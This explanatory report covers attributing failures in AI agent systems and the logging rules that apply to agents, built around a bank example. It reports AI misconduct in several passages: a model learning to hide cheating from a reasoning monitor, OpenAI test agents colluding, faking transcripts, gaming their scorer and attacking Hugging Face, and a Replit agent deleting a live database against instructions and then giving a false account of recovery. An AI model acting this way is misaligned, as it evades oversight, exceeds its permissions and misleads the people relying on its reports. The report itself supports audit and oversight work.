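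No agent in the example had that job, so the deletion is the best answer under both rules unless the instruction itself was a mistake. The missing check is a fault in the bank's process. The officer won't find it by searching the log for a faulty step, because nobody planned the check and the log has no step for it.

The bank can correct all three without first choosing a single culprit.

### How accurately models find the failing step

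Long logs take people a lot of time to read, so researchers have tested whether language models can read them instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents had tried to answer practical questions that often required web searches or work with files. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per failure, and the experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

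The team then tested three ways of having language models find the mistake in a log. A model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log in half and chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for identifying the step where it happened. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, among the leading reasoning models at the time, were not accurate enough for practical use.

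Some of those apparent errors may have been defensible answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. They found three problems, and some failures had more than one:

- In nine cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error.
- In five cases, more than one agent was at fault. For example, one agent told another to click on something that did not exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated and did not report the problem.
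- In seven cases, there was no clear error at the labelled step.

On the 15 failures with clear labels, GPT-4o found the right step 44% of the time and GPT-5 53%. On the 14 with uncertain labels, their accuracy was 24% and 7%. These samples are small, but the gap suggests that some failures have no single correct answer. Some newer tests allow for this. For example, *DeFA* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a successor dataset that accepts more than one answer for some failures.

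Incomplete logs are another cause of low accuracy. The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the failures, a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from such a log. They therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from three agent systems, recorded with the full inputs, tool results and settings.

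When a model had these full records, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When it had only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. In a comparison of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better than the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The drop in accuracy without full records gives the bank a strong reason to save the list of loans and the instruction that the clean-up agent read, as well as its delete call.

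The model in these tests also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The credit officer would also lack the correct answer until a reconciliation showed that the total should have been €800m.

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tried more recent models on part of Who&When for *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and seven small open models.

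| Test | Best accuracy for the agent | Best accuracy for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original tests (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, from full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When short logs, October 2026 | 66.7% (Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Who&When long logs, October 2026 | 82.1% (Opus 5) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29, so a random guess would find the right step in roughly 11% and 3% of cases. The best models do much better, but they still miss the right step in most long logs. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 long logs, in which case Opus 4.8 leads the next-best models by a single log. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may already be too low, but a bank's agents may make thousands of tool calls in one run, which would produce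 much longer logs than these.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers suggest. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on labelled failures. With its best prompt, Qwen 7B named the right step in 14.3% of the short logs, whereas the probe found it in 47.6%. Strengthening the connection between the relevant parts of the model raised the accuracy of its answers to 30.2%. A bank could use these methods only with a model whose internals it can access, and it would need labelled failures to train the probe.

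A common mistake is to blame a step that only inherited an error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps may look more faulty than the one that introduced the error. In the exposure example, the calculation produced a total that disagrees with the ledger, while the delete call looks like routine tidying. A model could easily blame the calculation, although its arithmetic was correct. The officer should therefore start at the step the model identifies and follow the data back from there.

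### Reruns and saved states

An answer based only on a log is a hypothesis. The officer could test it by running the agent again, but a simple rerun might not reproduce the deletion even if the log is accurate.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent rerun on the same input may act differently. Turning the randomness off helps, but small rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. The agent's environment will have changed too, since the €25m loan is no longer in system A for the agent to delete.

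A saved state removes some of these differences. It is a copy of what the agent depended on at a particular step. For the clean-up agent, it would need to include:

- the full context, including the instruction, the list of loans and any summaries or notes
- the model's exact version and settings
- the harness's version and the tools available to the agent
- a copy of system A from before the deletion

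The bank could then restart the agent from the point just before the deletion as often as it liked. The reruns should use the copy of system A so that the agent can't delete a real loan again.

Even with a saved state, one rerun says little. Suppose the agent deletes the loan in 60 of 100 unchanged reruns, as in the earlier illustration with the colleague's email. A single rerun would then have a 40% chance of ending without a deletion. Rare behaviour is harder still to reproduce. If an agent does something in 5% of runs, the chance of never seeing it in 20 reruns is:

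0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

A counterfactual rerun starts from the same saved state but changes one thing. The officer might get these results:

| Change | Deletions in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The instruction tells the agent to check the contracts first | 4 |
| The two similar loans have clearly different dates | 57 |

These results would suggest that the instruction mattered a great deal and the dates hardly at all. The comparison needs the unchanged reruns because, if the officer had tried the new instruction only once, the absence of a deletion could easily have been luck.

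Ma and colleagues built this kind of test into their debugging system, DoVer. It first divides a log into separate attempts at the task, and a model proposes a faulty step in each attempt. DoVer then edits the plan or a message at that step and reruns the agents from there, with the earlier context intact. If the task now succeeds, the result supports the model's proposal, and if the agents follow the edit and still fail, the result counts against it.

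The edits turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. In a different agent system, working on mathematics problems, the figure was 49%. DoVer could confirm or refute 30% to 60% of its hypotheses, leaving the rest unresolved. DoVer also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. A successful edit therefore shows one way the agents could have avoided the failure, but other steps may have been just as decisive.

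It can also be difficult to change only one thing. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an account of several investigations into models' misbehaviour, calls careful changes to the prompt or surroundings by far the most effective way to test an explanation, but warns that investigators may not know what a change altered. If the officer removed the colleague's email, the complaint about duplicates would be gone, but the context would also be shorter and might seem less urgent. Replacing the email with a neutral one of similar length would be a better test.

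A counterfactual rerun shows how a change affects the agent's behaviour under the saved conditions, but it can't establish with certainty what caused the original deletion. If the agent still deletes the loan in 4 of 100 reruns with the better instruction, it's possible that no instruction would have prevented the original deletion.

### Written reasoning as partial evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the clean-up agent wrote, just before the delete call, that the two loans had the same amount and date. This text is better evidence than an explanation written six months later, because it was already in the agent's context and could have influenced the deletion. But like an agent's citations, it may leave out something else that influenced the deletion.

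Training can make such omissions more likely. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI with a model that tended to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers penalized it during training for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning but often kept cheating. Anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the cheating had largely stopped.

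The paper recommends against strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning. The experiment suggests that a stated reason is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the agent wrote that it had not checked the contracts because that would take too long, the officer should take this seriously. If the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the agent may still have taken one. The officer should also find out whether the model's developer penalized its written reasoning during training, because the lack of a stated shortcut would then be even weaker evidence that the agent didn't take one.

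Written reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. If the agent wrote that the matching dates had convinced it, the officer could change the dates and rerun the agent. In the illustration above, this barely reduced the number of deletions, so the stated reason would look incomplete. *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends combining several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide, because investigators often cannot find out the true reason. In one of its cases, DeepSeek R1 deceived because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had constructed for it.

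### The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent was supposed to work alone on a practice target. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigation that followed shows how far even a well-funded effort can get in finding the cause.

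METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) comes from two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

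The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more.

The test mattered because an earlier set of about 285 transcripts had failed it. OpenAI had selected that set by searching for known signs of the intrusion, a method that tends to miss unexpected activity, and the set turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned only from the fuller set that agents had successfully faked some of the tool outputs in their own transcripts.

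The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from the nearest moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI could have made this work unnecessary by recording a time for every action.

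From these records, METR established the main sequence of events quite firmly. The agents' main message board started on 8 July. Most of their work there aimed to fool the program that would score their tests, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The attack spread rapidly on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in, and about 700 agents took part overall. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

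The agents' reasoning helped to explain why they faked tool outputs, which would otherwise look like an attempt to hide something from people. The agents wrote that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but a log of actions alone could not have revealed the agents' false belief. METR also looked for agents trying to disguise their reasoning and found none, which makes the reasoning somewhat more credible in this case.

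The reasons for joining the attack are less certain. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent.

| Reason found in the agents' reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
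| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Most agents were interested in both the scorer and solutions, but the two accounts differ on which mattered more. Even with thousands of pages of reasoning available, the motive assigned to an agent depends partly on how someone classifies the text.

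METR also acknowledges that it relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Those agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, and another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of the evidence.

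At least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7%, contained faked tool outputs. All the cases METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The investigators could not run counterfactual tests on the model that had done most of the work. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was understandable as a safety measure, but nobody outside the company could check whether the model would behave the same way again. A company could instead keep such a model in a sealed environment for approved tests.

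OpenAI did offer some evidence about the conditions behind the attack. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of these may have been impossible. Yet these 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Both findings are correlations, but the first is very strong and is consistent with the agents' statements that their tasks could not be solved.

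OpenAI also ran a later test of how readily a model would break into systems outside its task. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is counterfactual evidence that the model's setup mattered a great deal. But the experiments were preliminary, and they changed the harness and instructions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

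The incident has no obvious decisive step. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for other routes, and OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders to a security alert linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, this could count as a missed chance to recover, but nobody can rerun the events of July 2026 with a different decision on 27 June.

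METR wants companies to log incidents like the one at Hugging Face systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The central questions would be what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident covered only the motives, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

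### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted the deletion, wrote that it had "panicked", and said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and successfully restored the data.

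The agent's account mixed claims that deserve very different levels of trust.

| Claim | How someone could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the database | Look at the database and its change log | True |
| Nobody could restore the data | Try to restore a copy | False |
| It had panicked | Compare reruns from a saved state | Unknown |

The false claim was the most dangerous because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on the data. The agent's confession to the deletion may have made the claim more convincing. But an agent that correctly reports what it did can still be wrong about whether the data can be restored, and this one may not have tested the restore function before answering.

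The claim about panic is different because no record could confirm it directly. The agent wrote it after the event, in reply to a question that called for an explanation. People also often say they panicked when they apologize for a mistake, so a model trained on human writing could produce the word whatever had led to the deletion. If the log showed an error message or an empty query result just before the deletion, an investigator could rerun the agent with and without it. A large difference in how often the agent deleted data would support a more useful explanation, such as that it tends to delete data when a query returns nothing.

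The public record consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies, so outsiders can't run this test. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That would protect live data from an agent working in development, whatever caused its mistake. The example bank could similarly let its agents work only on a copy of system A until a person has approved their changes.

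## Rules on agent records now in force or in preparation

METR could reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs for some AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest, but this requirement probably would not cover the agents that calculated the €775m. Banking rules already cover that figure, but they deal with the data more than with the agents' actions.

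### Logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risks they pose, and its logging duties apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main rule. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and its logs must cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

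- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds agents for its own use could be both.

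Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events matter. A delete call would probably be relevant to monitoring an agent's operation, but Article 12 doesn't require the log to include the loan number.

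Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The example bank's credit officer starts looking after six months, and by then a company that kept the log only for the minimum period might have just deleted it. Under a separate rule, banks must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, so that law's retention periods would probably apply.

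Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. If an outside company runs the harness, the deployer may control very little of the log. A matching service like the one the clean-up agent consulted would also have its own record of the request. A 2026 amendment requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply tools or services for the system, except for most free and open-source tools. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment doesn't mention logs, so a provider would be wise to include them in the agreement.

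Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system as its instructions describe. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so the quality of its monitoring depends largely on its banking supervisor.

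### New dates and an exemption for older systems

The AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It sets two dates:

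- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

The logging duties may also become narrower for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. It could limit Articles 12 and 19, among other parts.

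Many older systems will be exempt, because the duties apply to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A bank that starts using an agent to score mortgage applicants in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the logs that the Act requires, as long as the agent's design does not change significantly.

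The exemption may matter less for agents because their developers change them often. A new model could greatly alter an agent's behaviour even if its tools and purpose stay the same. The exemption does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, so providers and authorities may well disagree.

The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe what kinds of system a certification body is competent to assess, and this mention adds no logging duty. Like any other AI system, an agent is high-risk if its use is high-risk.

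The European Union also gave its AI Office, which is part of the Commission, powers over records. The office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. It can order these companies to keep any data and documents it considers necessary, and fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. If a company ignores a formal request for information, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. An order to keep data could prevent a log from being deleted after an incident, but it would not recover actions the harness never recorded.

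### Why the €775m figure is probably outside the AI Act

Annex III covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons. The borrower in the exposure example is a company, so this entry doesn't apply.

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which set out how it interprets the high-risk categories. The public could comment until 23 June, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026).

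The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples from credit. A system is high-risk if it scores a person's creditworthiness from income and payment behaviour to support a mortgage decision. A system is not high-risk under this entry if its sole purpose is to monitor credit exposures for internal prudential reasons (the bank's own safety) after the bank has granted the credit. The agents' work on the €775m closely fits the second description.

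Suppose the clean-up agent also removed duplicates from the records of mortgage borrowers, and the bank used those records to score applicants for new loans. A wrongly deleted loan could then make an applicant look less indebted. Because of the word "sole", the bank could no longer rely on the example about monitoring exposures, although it might argue that cleaning data is too minor a step to make the agent high-risk. The bank might find it easier to log all of the agent's work to the same standard than to prove which deletions affected a person's score.

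### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Article 12 leaves the choice of events so open that technical standards could have a large effect on what providers record. Authorities presume that companies following a harmonised European standard meet the legal requirements it covers, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing the technical foundation. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a standard that connects this foundation to the AI Act.

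National members voted on the draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage. It describes common logging capabilities, sets requirements and provides an information model, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The information model could help auditors compare logs from different systems. The standard is meant for use with a risk management system, which suggests that companies will choose which events to log based on the risks they have identified. A bank might therefore not log the deletion of a valid loan if nobody there had thought of it as a risk.

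iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to adapt their logs to the published text.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft, as "prEN" indicates. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It applies to all sectors and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its requirements incorporate some of the content of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 by reference.

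The table of contents follows Article 12 closely. It has headings for events that point to hazardous situations, those that may indicate a substantial modification, and those that help providers and deployers monitor the system. Other headings cover storage, retention, privacy and log protection. One covers "continual reassessment of events to log", which would suit agents because a new tool can create a new kind of event. No heading mentions comparing the log with an independent record, although a broader heading could include that requirement.

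In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters here because a standard may set details that the law left out.

### NIST drafts and OWASP guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant draft guidance documents. As Zhao notes, NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole AI systems to future work. An agent's permissions are part of the system rather than the model, so the model's documentation would stay the same if the example bank allowed the clean-up agent to delete loans instead of only marking them.

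Zhao suggests that the record of each run identify the model, the versions of the tool descriptions, and controls such as approval steps. An auditor could then check whether the agent that ran was the one the company had documented.

The other draft, NIST AI 200-2, concerns evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies for the quality that matters. A good score on a public test of removing duplicates would be weak evidence that the agent could recognise duplicates among the bank's own loans.

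In its 2026 list of the main risks of AI agents, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, asks companies to log the arguments of tool calls, which the IETF draft's minimum fields omit. A bank that followed the OWASP guidance would have the loan number in its log.

Zhao found that standards bodies' drafts specify what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a particular claim. A bank could follow the drafts and still be unable to show that a person had approved every deletion.

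### Banking rules that already apply

In its January 2026 newsletter, the Basel Committee said it expects AI to improve how banks aggregate risk data. It considers good data management more important where banks use AI, because the quality of the output depends on the data. The newsletter doesn't mention AI agents or their logs. It is informational and creates no new guidance or expectations, so a supervisor could not cite it as a reason to demand an agent log.

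The older rules on risk data still apply when an agent does the work. BCBS 239 covers a figure because of what the bank uses it for, regardless of whether an analyst, a spreadsheet or an agent calculated it. The ECB's 2024 guide therefore applies to the €775m, which the bank compares with its €790m cap. It also applies to the earlier deletion in system A, because lineage starts when data is captured.

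The bank couldn't avoid these expectations by moving the agents to a subsidiary, because the Basel Committee says BCBS 239 applies to subsidiaries as well as whole groups. But neither BCBS 239 nor the ECB's guide itself creates legal duties, and outside the euro area the bank's obligations depend on national law and its supervisor.

### The instruments compared by five tests

The credit officer needs a record of the agents' actions, a path from the figure back to its sources, an independent record to compare with, and someone required to act on any difference. The bank also has to test whether its staff can find these records, because it can't know this any other way.

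| | AI Act (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | BCBS 239 and ECB guide | prEN 18229-1 (headings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supervisors' expectations, already in use | Draft standard with no legal force |
| Events logged | Yes, if relevant to one of three purposes | Partly, through records of manual changes and audit trails | Yes, this is its main subject |
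| Data traced to source | Silent, apart from some details for remote biometric identification | Yes, from capture to final report | No heading |
| Independent reconciliation | Silent | Yes, with accounting records and external sources | No heading |
| Named owner | People to oversee the system, but no owner for its data | Yes, data owners and responsible board members | No heading |
| Regular test of retrieval | Silent | Suggested for risk reports | No heading |

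ISO/IEC 24970 covers the same subject as prEN 18229-1, so it would probably have similar results on these tests. The NIST drafts cover documentation and evaluation, so they relate to these tests only indirectly.

"Silent" means that the three articles don't mention the subject. A provider whose log omits an important event may be breaking Article 12, but neither the provider nor the deployer has to compare the log with another record to check for omissions. The articles also contain nothing about protecting a log from later changes. Standards or a company's own rules would have to fill these gaps, because the existing wording can't confidently be interpreted to cover them.

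Other parts of the text are unclear, which is a smaller problem because guidance or a court could settle their meaning. If the Act did apply to the bank's agents, it would be unclear whether the delete call was a relevant event under the first purpose, because the Act is mainly concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an understated exposure to a company doesn't directly threaten any of these. The third purpose, monitoring the system's operation, is broader and would more easily cover the deletion, but a log entry with only the time and the tool's name might be enough to comply.

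The banking rules are already more useful for the €775m figure than the AI Act would be, because they call for a comparison that could reveal the missing €25m and for an owner who has to get the figure corrected.

The banking rules are less useful to the officer in finding out why the loan disappeared. The most relevant part is the ECB's good practice for logging manual changes, which a bank could extend to deletions by an agent. The bank would also need to keep the agent's prompt and the list of loans the agent had read, which is more than banks normally keep for an analyst's correction.

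Tests of retrieval are the least developed part of these rules. The Basel Committee suggests practice reports, which would show how quickly the example bank can total its exposure to the borrower, but not whether its staff can find the delete call that made the total wrong.

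## The argument for applying bank-style requirements to agents

The banking rules would help the credit officer notice the missing €25m, but the bank probably has no duty to keep the records that would explain it. A new requirement for agents could fill this gap by borrowing the banks' methods. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Lineage, independent reconciliation and a named owner make a bank figure checkable.
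2. Organizations can record agents' work in equivalent ways.
3. The agent and its operating team would not control all of these records.
4. Organizations would comply.

If all four are true, such a requirement would make agents' actions and data auditable after the fact.

### Whether the methods make bank figures checkable

Only two of 31 large banks fully complied with BCBS 239 in 2022. Critics can cite this, and it is a reason to doubt that other organizations would comply. But it mostly shows that banks failed to carry out the methods, so it is little evidence of what happens when a bank does carry them out. If the example bank has an independent ledger, comparing its records with that ledger reveals the €25m, however badly other banks manage their data. JPMorgan's surveillance gap is consistent with this interpretation, because the bank had exempted the exchanges' feeds from its checks.

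The premise is also modest, since it is only that somebody can check a figure. It does not depend on better data reducing losses, for which there is little evidence. It is sound provided that the ledger does not copy its balances from system A and that somebody acts on the break.

### Whether organizations can record agents' work in equivalent ways

A bank can recalculate an exposure figure from its sources because it knows the formula, but no known formula connects the text the clean-up agent read to its decision to delete a loan. If lineage requires a known transformation at every step, an agent's lineage has a gap at every model call.

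The problem is smaller if the bank records the decision separately from its effect. Software can record exactly what the deletion changed in system A. The bank can document the decision as it would an analyst's manual override, with the stated reason.

The premise is true of an agent's actions and their effects on data, but only partly true of its stated reasons. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that reliable records of why an agent acted are not yet available.

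Agents are in one respect easier to record than old bank systems, because their tool calls pass through the harness, which can log every call from the first run. Shah and Kathrotia's design requires no change to the model, because the harness sends each action through a wrapper that writes a record. Banks can also load the records into tools they already own. *NovaFabric* describes a recorder that exports agents' lineage as OpenLineage events or in W3C PROV formats, which existing data catalogues can read.

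| | Bank risk data | Agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Mostly repeats, so staff can map it in advance | The agent chooses it during the run |
| Transformation | A formula or written rule | A known effect, but no readable rule for the decision |
| Starting point | Old systems that may produce no events | A harness that can record from the first run |
| Second record | Usually a ledger | Exists for some actions and not for others |
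| Volume | A limited set of key figures | Up to thousands of tool calls in one run |
| Sensitive content | Mainly names, amounts and contract terms | Anything in a prompt, file or email that the model read |

A log of tool calls is not enough, however. In Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults, such a log led to the faulty step in only 16.7% of runs, compared with 98.3% for their full records. Many of the faults began outside the tool calls, for example in a summary that dropped a rule. An equivalent record therefore also has to include what the model read.

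*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out such a record in eight stages, from source data to effect and feedback. When work passes through several agents, the record shows the source of the instruction and the permission at each handover, who approved the action, and what changed. The last stage includes the effect because it becomes data for later work.

Nobody seems to have shown all of this working together. *Auditable Agents* tested its methods separately and acknowledges that it did not follow one deployed system from its actions through to an auditor's verdict.

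### Whether someone else would hold some of the records

Many agent actions have no ledger to reconcile with. If an agent chooses three loans out of forty to mention in a summary, no outside system records the choice.

The actions that most need checking usually change something outside the harness. A payment reaches another bank, an email passes through a mail server and a deletion changes a database. The organization can put an independent recorder at that point if none exists. The rules would have to require this, because operators may not do it unasked. Shah and Kathrotia's design leaves out the case of an operator who can rewrite the stored records, and they have no solution for actions an agent takes through an unlogged route.

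Failures to act are harder to find. Suppose the bank tells an agent to alert the officer whenever an exposure passes its cap, and the agent doesn't. Neither the harness nor any outside system has an entry for the alert, so comparing their records shows no discrepancy. Shah and Kathrotia cite a coding benchmark on which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions. An auditor could find a missing alert only by comparing the records with a list of what the agent should have done.

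The organization can either forbid actions that can't have an outside record or accept that its own log can't rule out unlogged ones. The premise can therefore be made true for most consequential actions, but it isn't true of agents in general.

### Whether organizations would comply

If the bank's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each one, reviewing a day's calls would take about 1,667 hours, or more than 200 people working eight-hour days. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) also describes full manual review as impractical, and suggests that people set limits for agents in advance instead of approving each output.

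Banks use software to compare loan records instead of checking every loan by hand, and staff investigate the mismatches. If 2,000 of the daily calls were consequential and 0.5% of those did not match an outside record, staff would have ten mismatches to investigate each day. That number is manageable, but matching finds only differences between records. If the harness and the database both recorded the deletion of the €25m loan, the two entries would match even if the deletion was a mistake. The bank would therefore also need to compare the data themselves with another source and have people examine a sample of matched actions.

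The worry that compliance would turn into paperwork is harder to answer. An organization could adopt a policy, name an owner who has no power and keep logs that nobody can search. Some banks considered themselves compliant for years while serious data problems continued.

Newer software may not help much with this. In Moody's *BCBS 239 in the agentic AI era*, Hemal Shah, a former head of data in banking, says of BCBS 239 work that "the technology is never the bottleneck". Shah blames data ownership, gaps in lineage and fragmented governance, and Moody's sees similar threats to the adoption of agents. "Never" is too strong, since the Basel Committee still lists old systems among the obstacles. But organizations that run agents can also have unclear data ownership, even if their software is new.

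A requirement is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if it tests results, for example by requiring the records of one particular action within a day. Even so, the weakest premise is that organisations will comply, since banks fell short of BCBS 239 despite clear expectations, large budgets and years to prepare. A narrower requirement that software can mostly fulfil has a better chance of being met, but only if failure has consequences.

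### A draft requirement in seven clauses

The draft below covers only consequential actions and data. An action is consequential if it moves money, changes or deletes records that others rely on, sends information outside the organization, or changes someone's permissions. Data are consequential if people or other systems use them for decisions or official reports.

1. The organization lists the consequential actions its agents can take and the consequential data they can affect. It updates the list before it gives an agent a new tool.
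2. As each consequential action happens, the harness records the agent, the model's version, the full arguments, the time, the result and any approval. It also saves the instructions and data that the model had read.
3. Each consequential data item has an identifier that leads to its sources and to every agent action that changed them. The organization keeps enough of the earlier versions to show what each action changed.
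4. A system that the agent and its operating team do not control also records each consequential action. The agent has no other route for taking that action.
5. At least once a day, software compares the two records of actions in both directions. It also compares consequential data with a source that the agents can't change, even indirectly. Staff investigate every break above a stated tolerance.
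6. Each agent and each consequential data item has a named owner, who can stop the agent or have the data corrected. An agent without an owner does not run.
7. Twice a year, somebody outside the operating team chooses ten past actions or figures without warning, at least five of them from outside records. The organization has one working day to produce the records and name the owner for each. If it fails, its agents may not take the kind of action involved until it passes a new drill.

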